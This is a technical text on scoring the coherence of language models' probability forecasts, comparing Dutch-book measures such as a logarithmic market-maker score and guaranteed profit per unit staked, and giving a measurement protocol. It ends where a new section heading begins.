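Counting samples assumes that if a model believes something with probability 70%, it will say it 70% of the time. Matta and colleagues call this assumption sampling faithfulness. In their notation, $c$ is the model's degree of belief in an answer, $g$ is the probability that it generates that answer, and the assumption is that $g = c$ for every question.

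A person who thinks rain is 60% likely, and must answer yes or no, will say yes every time because yes is more likely to be right. Sixteen such answers would give an estimate of 100%. The share of yes answers sampled from a model also depends on the temperature, which a researcher can change without changing what the model has learned. For a one-word answer, a temperature of 0.5, the value in Matta and colleagues' main experiments, squares the token probabilities and rescales them to total 1, so a 60/40 split becomes 69/31.

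Sampling at a temperature other than 1 can make coherent probabilities look incoherent. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model answers "yes" 70% of the time when asked whether it will rain, 70% when asked whether a train will be late, and 49% when asked whether both will happen, which is right if the two events are independent. At a temperature of 0.5, it answers "yes" 84.5%, 84.5% and 48% of the time. But if two events each have a probability of 84.5%, the probability that both happen must be at least 69%, so a bettor could make a sure profit from the probabilities at 0.5.

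Matta and colleagues acknowledge that a violation in sampled confidence may come from incoherent beliefs or from samples that don't faithfully reflect the model's beliefs. They rightly add that either cause rules out using the shares as coherent probabilities. But not knowing which cause is responsible is still a problem for a researcher who wants to say what the model believes rather than how it answers.

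Token probabilities can be informative. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) had language models classify news and found that predictions were more accurate when the token probabilities were more concentrated. An investment portfolio built from the high-confidence predictions had a Sharpe ratio, or return per unit of risk, about 20% higher than one built from all of them. Using the confidence the models stated gave no comparable gain. Part of the difference from Matta and colleagues' results may be that they asked the model to judge an answer already in the prompt, while Chen and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty as it made the classification.

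Putting an answer in the prompt can raise the model's confidence in it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan and assigns 60% both to his birth in 1980 and to his birth in 1990. They had a small Qwen model judge ten candidate answers separately for each of 1,000 trivia questions. Its total confidence across the ten answers tended to be higher on questions it had answered wrongly, which fits their idea that the model is more suggestible when it knows less. The answer it was most likely to generate matched the one it rated highest on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

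A written forecast is the number a user would see, and it can express a 2% chance. The frequency of an answer across sixteen samples can only be a multiple of 6.25%, and for a 2% event it would be zero about 72% of the time. The weakness of written forecasts is saturation, which a researcher can detect by looking at the answers.

### When the software misreads the answer

Software that reads token probabilities can read the wrong thing without producing an error message. This happened to Dragonevskiy three times when he put questions to models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in three formats: Russian yes-or-no, English true-or-false and a numbered choice in Russian. The software excluded a group of questions if recognised answers had less than half of the probability at the first token of the reply. This coverage filter caught none of the three failures on its own.

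In the first, a Cyrillic letter that stood for one of the options was also the first token of the Russian word for "true". The software confused the two and reversed the answers, so he had to discard the run. Coverage was still high, because the filter measures how much probability falls on recognised tokens, not whether the software interprets them correctly. In the second, the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message, was set for a reasoning mode that used up the first token of the reply before the answer began. In the third, answers to the numbered choice barely correlated with those in the other formats and flipped when he added an irrelevant preamble.

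Bets across formats exposed all three. Reversed answers are easy to miss within one format because the two probabilities still total 100%. If the model gives a claim 90% and its negation 10%, the software records 10% and 90%. But if another format correctly records 90% for the claim, a bettor can buy a bet on the claim at 0.10 and sell it at 0.90. A researcher who finds such a large profit should inspect the readout before drawing conclusions about the model.

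Some disagreement remained after Dragonevskiy dropped the numbered format. The mean sure profit between the other two formats was 0.151 per unit staked for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.064 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Since the bettor splits the stake between buying and selling, these profits correspond to average gaps of about 30 and 13 percentage points. The formats differ in both language and wording, so the gaps can't be attributed to either alone. The work is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers only small models.

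The 7-billion-parameter model also had a median profit of 0.0001 on Dragonevskiy's main measure, which pooled bets within each format. He later found that its answers were close to 0% or 100% on almost every type of question. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the model can handle uncertainty consistently.

### A protocol

The following steps assume a researcher who wants to measure the contradictions that users would meet.

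1. Write one prompt with a fixed role, date and set of facts, and change only the event. Leave out personal remarks and stray numbers.
2. Open a new session for each event. Run the whole panel in a single query as a separate experiment, with the events in random order.
3. Ask for a number with at least three decimal places, so that rounding accounts for very little of the score.
4. Before the main run, test the readout on claims with known answers, and on their negations. If "Paris is the capital of France" comes out at 5%, the software is reading the answers backwards.
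5. Put a sample of the events in a second answer format, and read the raw replies wherever the two formats differ most.
6. Run every query five times. Score each pass separately and then score the averaged answers. The difference shows how much of the incoherence comes from randomness.
7. Resend failed requests, and publish how many there were and why they failed. Andrews and Sarkar had to resend about 1% of their 345,500 requests to GPT-OSS-120B, nearly always because of rate limits or provider errors. A model that refuses some kinds of event needs separate treatment, because retrying until it answers can bias the results.
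8. Publish the spread of the answers beside the score, with the model version, temperature and reasoning setting. If nearly all the answers are close to 0%, 50% or 100%, a low score is weak evidence of coherence.

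## Scoring with a logarithmic market maker

A researcher can use a model's probabilities to compute the bettor's best guaranteed profit. If the prices never change, any contradiction, however small, allows unlimited profit, so the result is useless as a measure of incoherence. For example, if a model prices an event at 0.50 and its negation at 0.60, the bettor can sell one ticket on each for a sure profit of 0.10, or a thousand on each for a sure profit of 100.

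Andrews and Sarkar limit the sure profit by capping the bettor's total stake. Paleka and colleagues instead let the prices move against the bettor, so each extra ticket is a slightly worse deal than the one before, and the sure profit stops growing once the prices are coherent.

### A market maker whose prices move

The pricing rule comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who designed it for prediction markets with few traders. In such a market, a person who wants to bet may find nobody to take the other side. Hanson's solution is an automated market maker that always trades, raising the price of a ticket as people buy it and lowering the price as they sell. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, works out the logarithmic version. If a bettor moves the price of an event from $p$ to $r$, the bettor's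 gain is

$$\log r - \log p \ \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad \log(1-r) - \log(1-p) \ \text{ if it does not},$$

with natural logarithms.

For example, to push a price from 0.50 to 0.60, the bettor buys 0.405 of a ticket for 0.223, an average price of 0.55. If the event happens, the bettor receives 0.405, for a net gain of 0.182, which is log 0.6 − log 0.5. Otherwise the bettor loses the 0.223, which is log 0.5 − log 0.4.

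The gain depends only on where the price starts and ends, so the bettor can't earn more by splitting a trade into pieces or by trading back and forth. A bettor who knew that the event would happen could gain at most log 2, or 0.69, by pushing its price from 0.50 to 1. These amounts assume that the market maker's subsidy is 1, as in Paleka and colleagues' score. Every gain and loss is proportional to the subsidy.

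A market maker like this can still face a sure loss if its prices contradict each other. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, lists this among the design problems to solve and warns that errors in calculating probabilities could turn a market maker into a "money pump". Paleka and colleagues scored a model by how much money a bettor could extract in this way.

### The largest guaranteed profit

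Each question in a tuple gets its own market, which opens at the model's probability $p_i$. The bettor moves the prices to new values $r_i$, and then the questions resolve. Let $\Omega$ be the set of outcomes that the logic allows. The log-market score is

$$V = \max_{r}\ \min_{\omega \in \Omega}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(\omega), \qquad g_i(\omega) = \begin{cases} \log r_i - \log p_i & \text{if question } i \text{ resolves yes in } \omega,\\ \log(1-r_i) - \log(1-p_i) & \text{if it resolves no.}\end{cases}$$

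The bettor's choice of new prices determines their total gain in each possible outcome. The score is the largest total gain they can guarantee whatever the outcome.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 to two wordings of one question. The bettor moves both prices to the same value, and is guaranteed a profit if that value is between 0.529 and 0.576. The guaranteed profit is largest at 0.555, where it is 0.095.

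The score can also be interpreted without betting. A forecast's log score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and higher is better. For example, a forecast of 60% scores log 0.6 if the event occurs and log 0.4 if it doesn't. Each $g_i$ is the log score of the new forecast minus that of the old one. The log-market score is therefore the largest total improvement in log score that anyone can guarantee by replacing the model's forecasts before knowing any of the outcomes.

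If the model's forecasts are coherent, the score is zero, by the same averaging argument as in de Finetti's theorem. No replacement forecasts have a better average log score under the probability distribution that the original forecasts come from, so none can do better in every outcome.

For incoherent forecasts, Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, prove a result that identifies the best trade. Applied to separate yes-or-no markets, it says that

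$$V = \min_{r \text{ coherent}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[ r_i \log\frac{r_i}{p_i} + (1-r_i)\log\frac{1-r_i}{1-p_i} \right].$$

The term in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The score is this distance from the model's forecasts to the nearest coherent ones, and the bettor earns that amount by moving the prices to the coherent forecasts.

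In the definition, the bettor picks prices and then faces the worst outcome. The proof reverses this order, so that an opponent announces a probability for each outcome before the bettor trades. The bettor's best reply is to move each price to the announced probability, which gives an average gain equal to the sum above. To minimize that gain, the opponent announces the coherent probabilities nearest to the model's. A theorem about games of this type shows that the result is the same in either order.

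De Finetti's proof also moved from the model's answer to the nearest coherent point, but it measured distance in the ordinary way.

### Negation

Let $p$ be the model's price for an event and $q$ its price for the negation. The best new prices are coherent, so the bettor sets them to $r$ and $1-r$. The total gain is

$$\log\frac{r^2}{p(1-q)} \ \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad \log\frac{(1-r)^2}{(1-p)\,q} \ \text{ if it does not.}$$

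Raising $r$ increases the first gain and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

$$r = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-q)}}{\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}},$$

and putting this back into either gain gives the score:

$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

| Event | Negation | Total | Corrected event | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
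| 50% | 51% | 101% | 49.5% | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 60% | 110% | 44.9% | 0.010 |
| 60% | 60% | 120% | 50.0% | 0.041 |
| 90% | 20% | 110% | 85.7% | 0.020 |
| 89% | 1% | 90% | 96.6% | 0.057 |

The model has in effect given two probabilities for the event, $p$ directly and $1-q$ through the negation. In the last row these are 89% and 99%, or odds of about 8 to 1 and 99 to 1. The corrected odds are the geometric mean of the two, about 28 to 1. This is a probability of about 97%, which is closer to the more confident forecast than the simple average of 94% is.

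The formula is also the Rényi divergence of order 1/2 between the two opinions, in the form given in *Bayesian fractional posteriors* (2016). According to *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012), this is the only order for which the divergence is symmetric. Because of this symmetry, the consistency score does not depend on which of the two questions came first.

For two opinions a small distance $d$ apart, with an average of $m$, the score is approximately

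$$V \approx \frac{d^2}{4\,m(1-m)}.$$

Doubling the gap therefore quadruples the score, as the second and third rows show. The last row scores more than five times as high as the second, although both totals miss 100% by ten points, because its denominator is smaller. The denominator is about 0.99 at the second row's average of 45% and about 0.23 at the last row's average of 94%.

This extra weight on extreme forecasts comes from the logarithm, not from the guaranteed profit. Paleka and colleagues' general definition allows any proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which honest probabilities get the best expected score. With the Brier score in place of the log score, the guaranteed improvement would be the squared distance to the nearest coherent point, which is 0.005 for both 50/60 and 89/1. Paleka and colleagues disliked this equal treatment in Fluri and colleagues' negation formula.

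Hanson preferred the logarithm for a different reason. He proved that the logarithmic rule is the only one under which a bet on A given B always leaves the market's probability of B unchanged. This advantage applies when a single market maker covers all combinations of events. It doesn't matter for Paleka and colleagues' score, in which each question has its own market and a trade in one never moves the price in another.

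### A conditional question whose condition may not be met

The conditional check involves three questions: whether it will rain, whether the train will be late given rain, and whether both will happen. Suppose a model's forecasts are 60%, 70% and 25%. The first two imply a 42% chance that both will happen, so the forecasts are inconsistent.

There are three possible outcomes: a wet morning with a late train, a wet morning with an on-time train, and a dry morning, in which case the market maker cancels the bets on the conditional question. The bettor moves the prices to 53.8%, 61.3% and 32.9%, which are coherent because 53.8% of 61.3% is 32.9%. The table shows the gain from each market.

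| Outcome | Rain | Late given rain | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, train late | −0.110 | −0.133 | +0.276 | 0.033 |
| Wet, train on time | −0.110 | +0.255 | −0.112 | 0.033 |
| Dry | +0.145 | 0 | −0.112 | 0.033 |

Paleka and colleagues solve the equations for the general case. If the three prices are $a$, $b$ and $c$, the score is

$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{ab\,c} + \sqrt{(1-ab)(1-c)}\right).$$

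They correctly note that this check doesn't reduce to comparing the model's probability of rain with the one implied by its other two answers. But the formula does reduce to comparing $ab$ with $c$, here 42% and 25%. The score is exactly what the model would get for giving those two probabilities to two wordings of one question.

The score can therefore stay low despite large errors about unlikely conditions. Suppose a model gives a 2% chance of a snowstorm, a 90% chance of a late train given a snowstorm, and a 0.4% chance of both. The first and last answers imply that a late train is only 20% likely given a snowstorm, not 90%. Yet the score compares 1.8% (90% of 2%) with 0.4% and comes to 0.005, half of Paleka and colleagues' threshold for a failed check. This low score is right for a bettor, since the market maker will cancel the conditional bet 98% of the time. But the contradiction is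 serious for a user who wants to know what would happen in a snowstorm, and the model still passes the check.

### A second score based on sampling noise

Paleka and colleagues replaced the earlier formulas to gain a common unit, which those formulas lacked, and to tolerate noise. They argue that nobody should discard an election model because it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Treated as two answers to the same question, those forecasts score 0.0004 with the logarithmic market maker.

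The bettor's profit and a companion measure called the frequentist metric both serve these two aims. The frequentist metric measures how surprising the model's answers would be if they came from a forecaster who was consistent apart from sampling error. This forecaster runs a simulator of the world $n$ times and reports the share of runs in which the event happens. If the event's true probability is $p$, the reported share has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/n$.

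The forecaster must use a fresh batch of runs for each question. With the same runs for an event and its negation, the two shares would always add up to exactly 100%. With separate batches, the total scatters around 100%, and the variances of the two reports add. The frequentist score for negation is the size of the deviation divided by the corresponding standard deviation, with $n$ removed:

$$\frac{|p+q-1|}{\sqrt{p(1-p) + q(1-q) + 0.001}}.$$

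The 0.001 prevents division by zero when the model answers 0% or 100%. For the other checks, Paleka and colleagues use the same method to calculate how much sampling error would affect the condition. If forecasts satisfy an inequality, such as the one for consequence, the score is zero.

They set the threshold for failing a check at 0.129, which comes from taking $n$ as 400 and allowing 2.58 standard deviations. A forecaster that actually worked by counting 400 fresh runs would exceed it about once in a hundred negation checks. They chose 400 to make the frequentist threshold agree with the one for the log-market score, not to estimate any model's noise. The two nearly agree: forecasts of 50% and 59% for a question and its negation score 0.128 and just pass, while 50% and 60% score 0.143 and fail.

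The two scores are more closely related than their descriptions suggest. On equality checks such as negation and AND-OR, the log-market score is approximately half the square of the frequentist score when the forecasts are away from 0% and 100%. For example, if a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation, the frequentist score is 0.143 and the log-market score is 0.0102, which is half of 0.143 squared. So if both scores rank two models the same way, the second adds little evidence.

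The average scores can still change by different amounts, because squaring gives large violations more weight. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares a small model before and after further training. The average violation fell by 15% on the log-market score but by only 4% on the frequentist one. On the consequence check alone, it fell by 67% and 39%, respectively. If every violation had shrunk by 39%, the squares would have shrunk by 63%.

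By its own logic, the frequentist score is too strict on conditional questions when the condition is rare. It is computed as if the model's 70% for a late train given rain were a share of 400 simulator runs, like any other forecast. But a forecaster who counted runs could use only those in which it rained. If rain had a 5% chance, about 20 of the 400 runs would be relevant, and the conditional forecast would be far noisier than the score allows for.

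### The 0.01 threshold

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if its log-market score is at least 0.01. They acknowledge that they had to choose some threshold, and they chose this one because it corresponds to giving the Democrats and the Republicans a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.

That description holds only when the two parties are about level. Splits of 55/55, 50/60, 90/20 and 99/11 all add up to 110%, but the first two score 0.01005 and 0.0102, while 90/20 scores twice the threshold and 99/11 more than five times the threshold. Much smaller deviations fail when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. For example, a model that gives an event 1% and its negation 96%, a total of 97%, scores 0.0103.

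The discrepancy needed to fail also depends on the check. With prices near 50%, a negation check fails when the two probabilities add up to about ten points more or less than 100%. In the AND-OR check, the probabilities of two events should have the same sum as the probabilities that at least one happens and that both happen. For example, if each event is at 50%, the other two probabilities could be 75% and 25%. Here the discrepancy has to reach about thirteen points, because the bettor spreads the correction over four prices instead of two, and the market maker loses less when each price moves less.

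Extra questions can also raise the score. If a model gives 50% to one wording of a question and 60% to another, the score is 0.0102. If it gives 50% to two wordings and 60% to two others, the disagreement is no wider, but the score doubles to 0.0203 because the bettor profits in twice as many markets. All scores are in the same unit, as Paleka and colleagues wanted, in that one can add the profits. But equal scores on two different checks don't mean that the model made equally large mistakes.

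Counting failures also ignores how large each violation is. A negation pair at 54.8% and 54.8% passes while one at 55% and 55% fails, and a pair at 90% and 90% counts the same as one at 55% and 55%. Researchers should also report the average score, and recount the failures at thresholds of 0.005 and 0.02 to check whether the ranking of models depends on the threshold. Because the score grows with the square of the gap between the total and 100%, these thresholds correspond to negation totals of roughly 107% and 114% near the middle of the scale.

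### Forecasts near 0% and 100%

Whether a score should react so strongly to extreme forecasts depends on how people use them. An insurer who charges for a 1% risk when the risk is 4% will pay out four times what it expected, but one who charges for a 50% risk when the risk is 53% will pay out only about 6% more. For uses like this, the log-market score is right to react more strongly to extreme forecasts.

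However, the weight has no upper limit. If a model gives one wording of a question 0% and another 100%, the score is infinite, and so is any average that includes it. Less extreme cases can also dominate the average. A model that answers 0% and 90% to two wordings scores 2.3. Paleka and colleagues drew 200 tuples for each check from the forecasting websites, and in a set of that size, this one pair would add 0.012 to the average. That would put the average above the threshold for a failed check even if the other 199 pairs were coherent.

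The frequentist score handles this better because the 0.001 in its denominator keeps it finite. A researcher can also keep the log-market score finite by raising forecasts below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowering those above 99.9% to 99.9%. The worst score for two wordings is then about 5.5. These limits determine how much the worst contradictions count, so the researcher should publish them with the results.

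Rounding matters for the same reason. A coherent forecaster might give 0.4% to A, 0.4% to B without A, and 0.8% to at least one of the two. Rounded to whole percentages, these answers become 0%, 0% and 1%, which violate the BUT condition and score 0.01005 only because of the rounding. The same rounding in the middle of the scale, from 30.4%, 20.4% and 50.8% to 30%, 20% and 51%, gives a score of about 0.00008. Using four decimal places, as in Andrews and Sarkar's queries, would reduce the error near zero to about 0.0001.

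### Computing the best trade

Negation, paraphrase and the conditional check have exact formulas. For the other checks, Paleka and colleagues found the algebra too convoluted and wrote a numerical method. It starts at the model's prices and moves them gradually, at speeds that make the bettor's gain grow equally fast in every outcome. Finding those speeds at each moment requires solving a set of linear equations, one for each outcome, with one unknown for each question. The method stops when the equations have no solution, because no small trade can then raise the gain in every outcome at once. The final prices are the corrected forecasts, which Paleka and colleagues also used to build a more consistent forecaster.

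Equalising the bettor's gains across outcomes gives the largest guaranteed profit when a tuple has as many possible outcomes as questions, as in all seven equality checks. Consequence, AND and OR each have one more outcome than questions, and there the best bet leaves the gains unequal. Suppose a model gives rain today 60% and rain at some point this week 50%. The bettor moves both prices to about 55%, gaining 0.010 if it rains today or stays dry all week, and about 0.21 if today is dry and it rains later. The guaranteed profit is therefore 0.010. A general optimisation routine can handle all ten checks, because any local maximum of the worst-case gain, as a function of the new prices, is also the global maximum.

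Larger sets of events are harder to score because they can have too many possible outcomes to list. Kroer and colleagues computed the nearest coherent prices for bets on a 64-team basketball tournament, with about 5,000 kinds of ticket and $2^{63}$ possible outcomes. They avoided listing the outcomes by describing them with constraints and calling an integer-programming solver at every step. They also had to adapt their algorithm because the slope of the logarithmic score becomes infinite as prices approach 0 or 1. With a limit of 30 minutes per attempt, the computation first succeeded after 45 of the 63 games had been played, when far fewer outcomes remained. Tuples of two to four questions don't need these methods, but a single log-market score for hundreds of linked news questions might.

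## Scoring by guaranteed profit per unit staked

A researcher can also leave the model's prices fixed and limit how much the bettor trades. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of whether language models can do Bayesian inference, sets no limit and therefore records only whether a Dutch book exists, not how large it is. Andrews and Sarkar instead allow the bettor one ticket in total, split among the events in any way. The score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee.

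### The linear program

As in de Finetti's theorem, $p_i$ is the model's price for event $E_i$, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the event happens in atom $\omega_j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The stake $b_i$ is the number of tickets the bettor buys on $E_i$, with a minus sign for tickets sold. The profit per unit staked is

$$\ell(p) = \max_{|b_1|+\dots+|b_n|\,\le\,1}\ \ \min_{j}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

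The limit applies to the number of tickets rather than the money staked, so a ticket bought for 0.01 uses as much of it as one bought for 0.90.

To turn this into a linear program, write each stake as $b_i = u_i - v_i$, where $u_i$ is the number of tickets bought and $v_i$ the number sold, and let $t$ be the guaranteed profit. The solver then maximises $t$ subject to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - v_i)(M_{ij}-p_i) \ge t \ \text{ for every atom } \omega_j, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i+v_i)\le 1, \qquad u_i, v_i \ge 0.$$

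There is one profit constraint for each atom. The one-day stock panel has only four, although large panels can have too many to list.

Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the program with an unusually incoherent set of answers from that panel. A model gave a 0.4000 chance that a stock's normalised return would fall between −1 and 0, a 0.3833 chance that it would fall between 0 and 1, and a 0.8167 chance that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 0.7833, less than the third. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third on one of the narrow ranges and pays out a third on the wide one. Otherwise no ticket pays. The bettor keeps 0.0111 either way. The best stakes on the panel's other eleven events are zero.

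### Why the profit equals the largest adjustment

The score is also a distance, the smallest $\varepsilon$ such that moving each probability by at most $\varepsilon$ can make the whole set coherent. In the example, raising the probabilities of the narrow ranges to 0.4111 and 0.3944 and lowering that of the wide one to 0.8056 removes the contradiction and moves each by 0.0111.

The proof has four steps.

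1. Replace the worst atom with an opponent who assigns a probability $\pi_j$ to each atom. An average of the bettor's profits is never below the smallest of them, and the opponent can put all the weight on the worst atom, so the guaranteed profit doesn't change. The bettor's average profit is $\sum_i b_i(c_i - p_i)$, where $c_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\pi_j$ is the coherent price of $E_i$ under the opponent's probabilities.
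2. Let the opponent move before the bettor. The minimax theorem says that this leaves the result unchanged, because the average profit is linear in the stakes and in the probabilities, and both players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. The proof for the logarithmic market maker reverses the order in the same way.
3. The bettor now knows the coherent prices $c_i$. A whole ticket on $E_i$ earns $|c_i - p_i|$ on average if the bettor buys when the model's price is too low and sells when it is too high. The best plan is to put the entire stake on the event with the largest gap.
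4. The opponent chooses the coherent prices that make the largest gap as small as possible. Therefore

$$\ell(p) = \min_{c\ \text{coherent}}\ \max_{i}\ |c_i - p_i|.$$

A researcher can use this to check the solver by hand. The bets show that a sure profit of at least 0.0111 is possible. The adjusted prices show that no bettor can guarantee more, because coherent prices allow no sure profit, and moving every price by at most 0.0111 can add at most 0.0111 to the profit on one ticket.

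### Comparison with the log-market score

For an event priced at $p$ and its negation priced at $q$, the smallest repair splits the error evenly between the two, so the score is

$$\ell = \frac{|p+q-1|}{2}.$$

Answers of 50% and 60% score 0.05, and so do answers of 89% and 1%. The log-market score is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

Which behaviour is better depends on how people use the forecasts. If a company will lose $1,000 if an event happens and wants to set aside the expected loss, a ten-point error in the probability changes that amount by $100, whether the forecast is 50% or 89%. The profit per unit staked correctly treats these errors alike. For rare risks, where ratios matter more, the log-market score is the better guide. Forecasts of 0.1% and 2% for two wordings of a question score 0.0095 per unit staked, the same as forecasts of 50% and 51.9%, but the log-market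 score is 0.012 for the first pair and 0.0004 for the second.

The log-market score also gives more weight to large errors. Doubling a gap roughly quadruples the log-market score but only doubles the profit per unit staked. Suppose one model answers 50% and 55% on each of 100 negation pairs, while another is coherent on 90 pairs and answers 50% and 80% on the other ten. The first model looks worse on average profit per unit staked (0.025 against 0.015), but the second looks worse on average log-market score (0.0105 against 0.0025).

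### Properties of the score

The profit per unit staked is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent, because only coherent probabilities are at distance zero from the nearest coherent set. It can't exceed 1, because no probability can change by more than 1. If a model assigns 0% and 100% to two equivalent wordings of a question, the score is 0.5, whereas the log-market score is infinite.

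Rounding a coherent forecaster's answers to four decimal places can produce a score of at most 0.00005, however many events the panel contains. The log-market score has no such simple limit, because rounding errors add up across questions.

Adding events to a panel can't lower the score, because the bettor can ignore them. Scores from panels of different sizes therefore can't be compared, even for one model. When Andrews and Sarkar pooled the next-day events for two stocks, the pooled score was always the larger of the two separate scores, because the bettor puts the whole stake on the stock with the higher score. The average score over all dates rose, although the model's answers were the same.

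The score therefore also reflects the worst contradiction, not the number of contradictions. Ten unrelated negation pairs, each with forecasts of 50% and 60%, score 0.05, the same as one such pair.

A new answer can raise the score a lot even if it conflicts with no single earlier answer. Suppose a model gives 51% to rain with a late train and 50% to rain with a punctual one. These can't both happen, and they total 101%, so the score is 0.005. If the model also gives rain 80%, the score rises to 0.07, because the first two answers imply 101% for rain. Yet 80% is compatible with either of the other answers alone, so a search for the smallest contradictory set would find only the 51% and the 50%. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, use a case like this to prove that no score can be zero only for coherent answers, change continuously with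 the answers, and ignore any answer that belongs to no smallest contradictory set. The profit per unit staked lacks the third property, which is reasonable because the 80% does make the answers more incoherent.

Averaging a model's answers before scoring can't raise the guaranteed profit, so it tends to favour models with more passes. Andrews and Sarkar ran GPT-OSS-120B five times and 14 other models once each, but they scored each pass separately, so the comparison is fair.

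### Other ways to limit the bets

De Finetti's theorem separates coherent forecasts from incoherent ones but doesn't measure the degree of incoherence. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, proposed measuring it by dividing the sure loss by an amount that the forecaster or the bettor sets aside to cover the bets. They had people in mind, and one of their later examples is a statistician who always tests hypotheses at the 5% significance level, however precise the data. This amounts to giving the same hypothesis a prior probability of 76% in one case and 67% in another, so a bettor can make a Dutch book against the statistician.

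*Measures of incoherence* (2002) compares three ways to measure the size of a single bet: the number of tickets, the most the forecaster could lose, and the most the bettor could lose. The sizes of several bets can be combined by adding them up or by taking the largest. The paper shows that, among combination rules that meet seven reasonable conditions, adding gives the lowest score and taking the largest gives the highest. If a forecaster gives 60% to both an event and its complement, the bettor sells one ticket on each for a sure profit of 0.2. The score is 0.1 if the tickets are added up and 0.2 if only the largest bet counts. Andrews and Sarkar's score counts tickets and adds them up.

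The choice can change which of two forecasters looks worse. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999), also by Schervish and colleagues, gives an example with three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Prices of 60%, 70% and 20% have the same total as three prices of 50%, but they allow a higher profit relative to the bettor's possible losses. Raising the 50% prices slightly makes the ranking depend on the choice. In the table, Ann gives the outcomes 60%, 70% and 20%, and Ben gives each of them 52%.

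| What the score limits | Ann | Ben | Who looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of tickets | 0.167 | 0.187 | Ben |
| Number of tickets on each outcome | 0.500 | 0.560 | Ben |
| Forecaster's possible losses, added up | 0.333 | 0.359 | Ben |
| Bettor's possible losses, added up | 0.429 | 0.389 | Ann |
| Nothing, but prices move (log-market score) | 0.205 | 0.212 | Ben |

Ann looks worse in the fourth row because selling a ticket at a high price puts little money at risk. The bettor sells Ann tickets on her first two outcomes for 1.30 and pays out at most 1, for a sure profit of 0.30. Separately, these bets could lose 0.40 and 0.30, so the profit is 0.30 on 0.70 at risk. Against Ben, the bettor sells all three tickets for a profit of 0.56, but the possible losses add up to 1.44, so the return is lower. An investor with limited cash would rather trade with Ann, but a researcher measuring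 distance from coherence would judge Ben's probabilities to be worse.

Computer scientists approached the same problem without betting. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) measures inconsistency by the smallest changes to the stated probabilities that would restore consistency. De Bona and Finger showed that several of the betting scores and distance scores are equal, and noted that Robert Nau had already mentioned similar results. They proved that when the total stake is limited, the maximum guaranteed profit equals the largest single adjustment, as derived above. When each stake is limited separately, it equals the sum of all the adjustments.

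Limits on possible losses correspond to relative changes in the forecaster's probabilities. For example, if a forecaster gives 40% to each of two outcomes, one of which must happen, a bettor can buy a ticket on each for a total of 0.80 and receive 1, a return of 25%. Raising each probability by 25%, from 40% to 50%, removes the contradiction.

Limiting each stake separately goes back to the philosopher Julia Staffel. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, she argued that one particular Dutch book score, together with a matching distance, best captures how incoherent a whole set of beliefs is. According to De Bona and Finger, her version required every bet to be either one full ticket or nothing, and they proved that it misses some contradictions. For example, suppose a model gives 40% to each pair of the three lowest stock ranges and 65% to all three together. Each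 range belongs to two of the pairs, so the three pairs should total twice 65%, or 130%, but they total 120%. To profit, the bettor must sell twice as many tickets on the three ranges together as they buy on each pair, which is impossible with whole tickets limited to one per event. De Bona and Finger therefore allowed any stake up to one ticket.

Scores based on possible losses can jump to extreme values, a practical drawback for language models, which often answer 0% or 100%. If a model gives 100% to both an event and its negation, the bettor can sell it both tickets without risking anything, so the profit relative to the bettor's possible loss is infinite. If a model gives 0.1% to something impossible, it loses everything it puts at risk, so the score based on the model's possible loss is 1, the maximum. Schervish and colleagues showed that the score per ticket, which is 0.001 for the impossible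 event, avoids such jumps.

### Which score to use

- To compare models on one fixed panel with known logic, use the profit per unit staked. It covers every contradiction in the panel, and a few answers of 0% or 100% can't dominate the average. Keep the panel identical for all models.
- For separate checks on news questions, where the full set of possible outcomes is hard to list, either score works on each check. Report every kind of check separately, because both scores depend on the number of questions. With the profit per unit staked, a ten-point error scores 0.05 on negation but 0.025 on AND-OR, since the bettor splits the stake among four questions instead of two.
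- For forecasts of rare events, use the log-market score, and publish the limits placed on answers near 0% and 100%.
- To find out how much incoherence there is in a panel, and not only how bad the worst case is, limit each stake separately. This total also grows with the panel, so it needs the same fixed set of events.
- To correct the forecasts as well as score them, use the log-market score. Its corrected prices are unique if the questions are unconditional and no answer is exactly 0% or 100%. The linear program can leave many equally good corrections, because it only limits the largest change.
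- For conditional questions about unlikely conditions, don't rely on either score. The snowstorm forecasts that pass the log-market check also score only about 0.005 per unit staked. Compare the stated conditional probability with the implied one directly.

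## How much coherence a limited reasoner can reach

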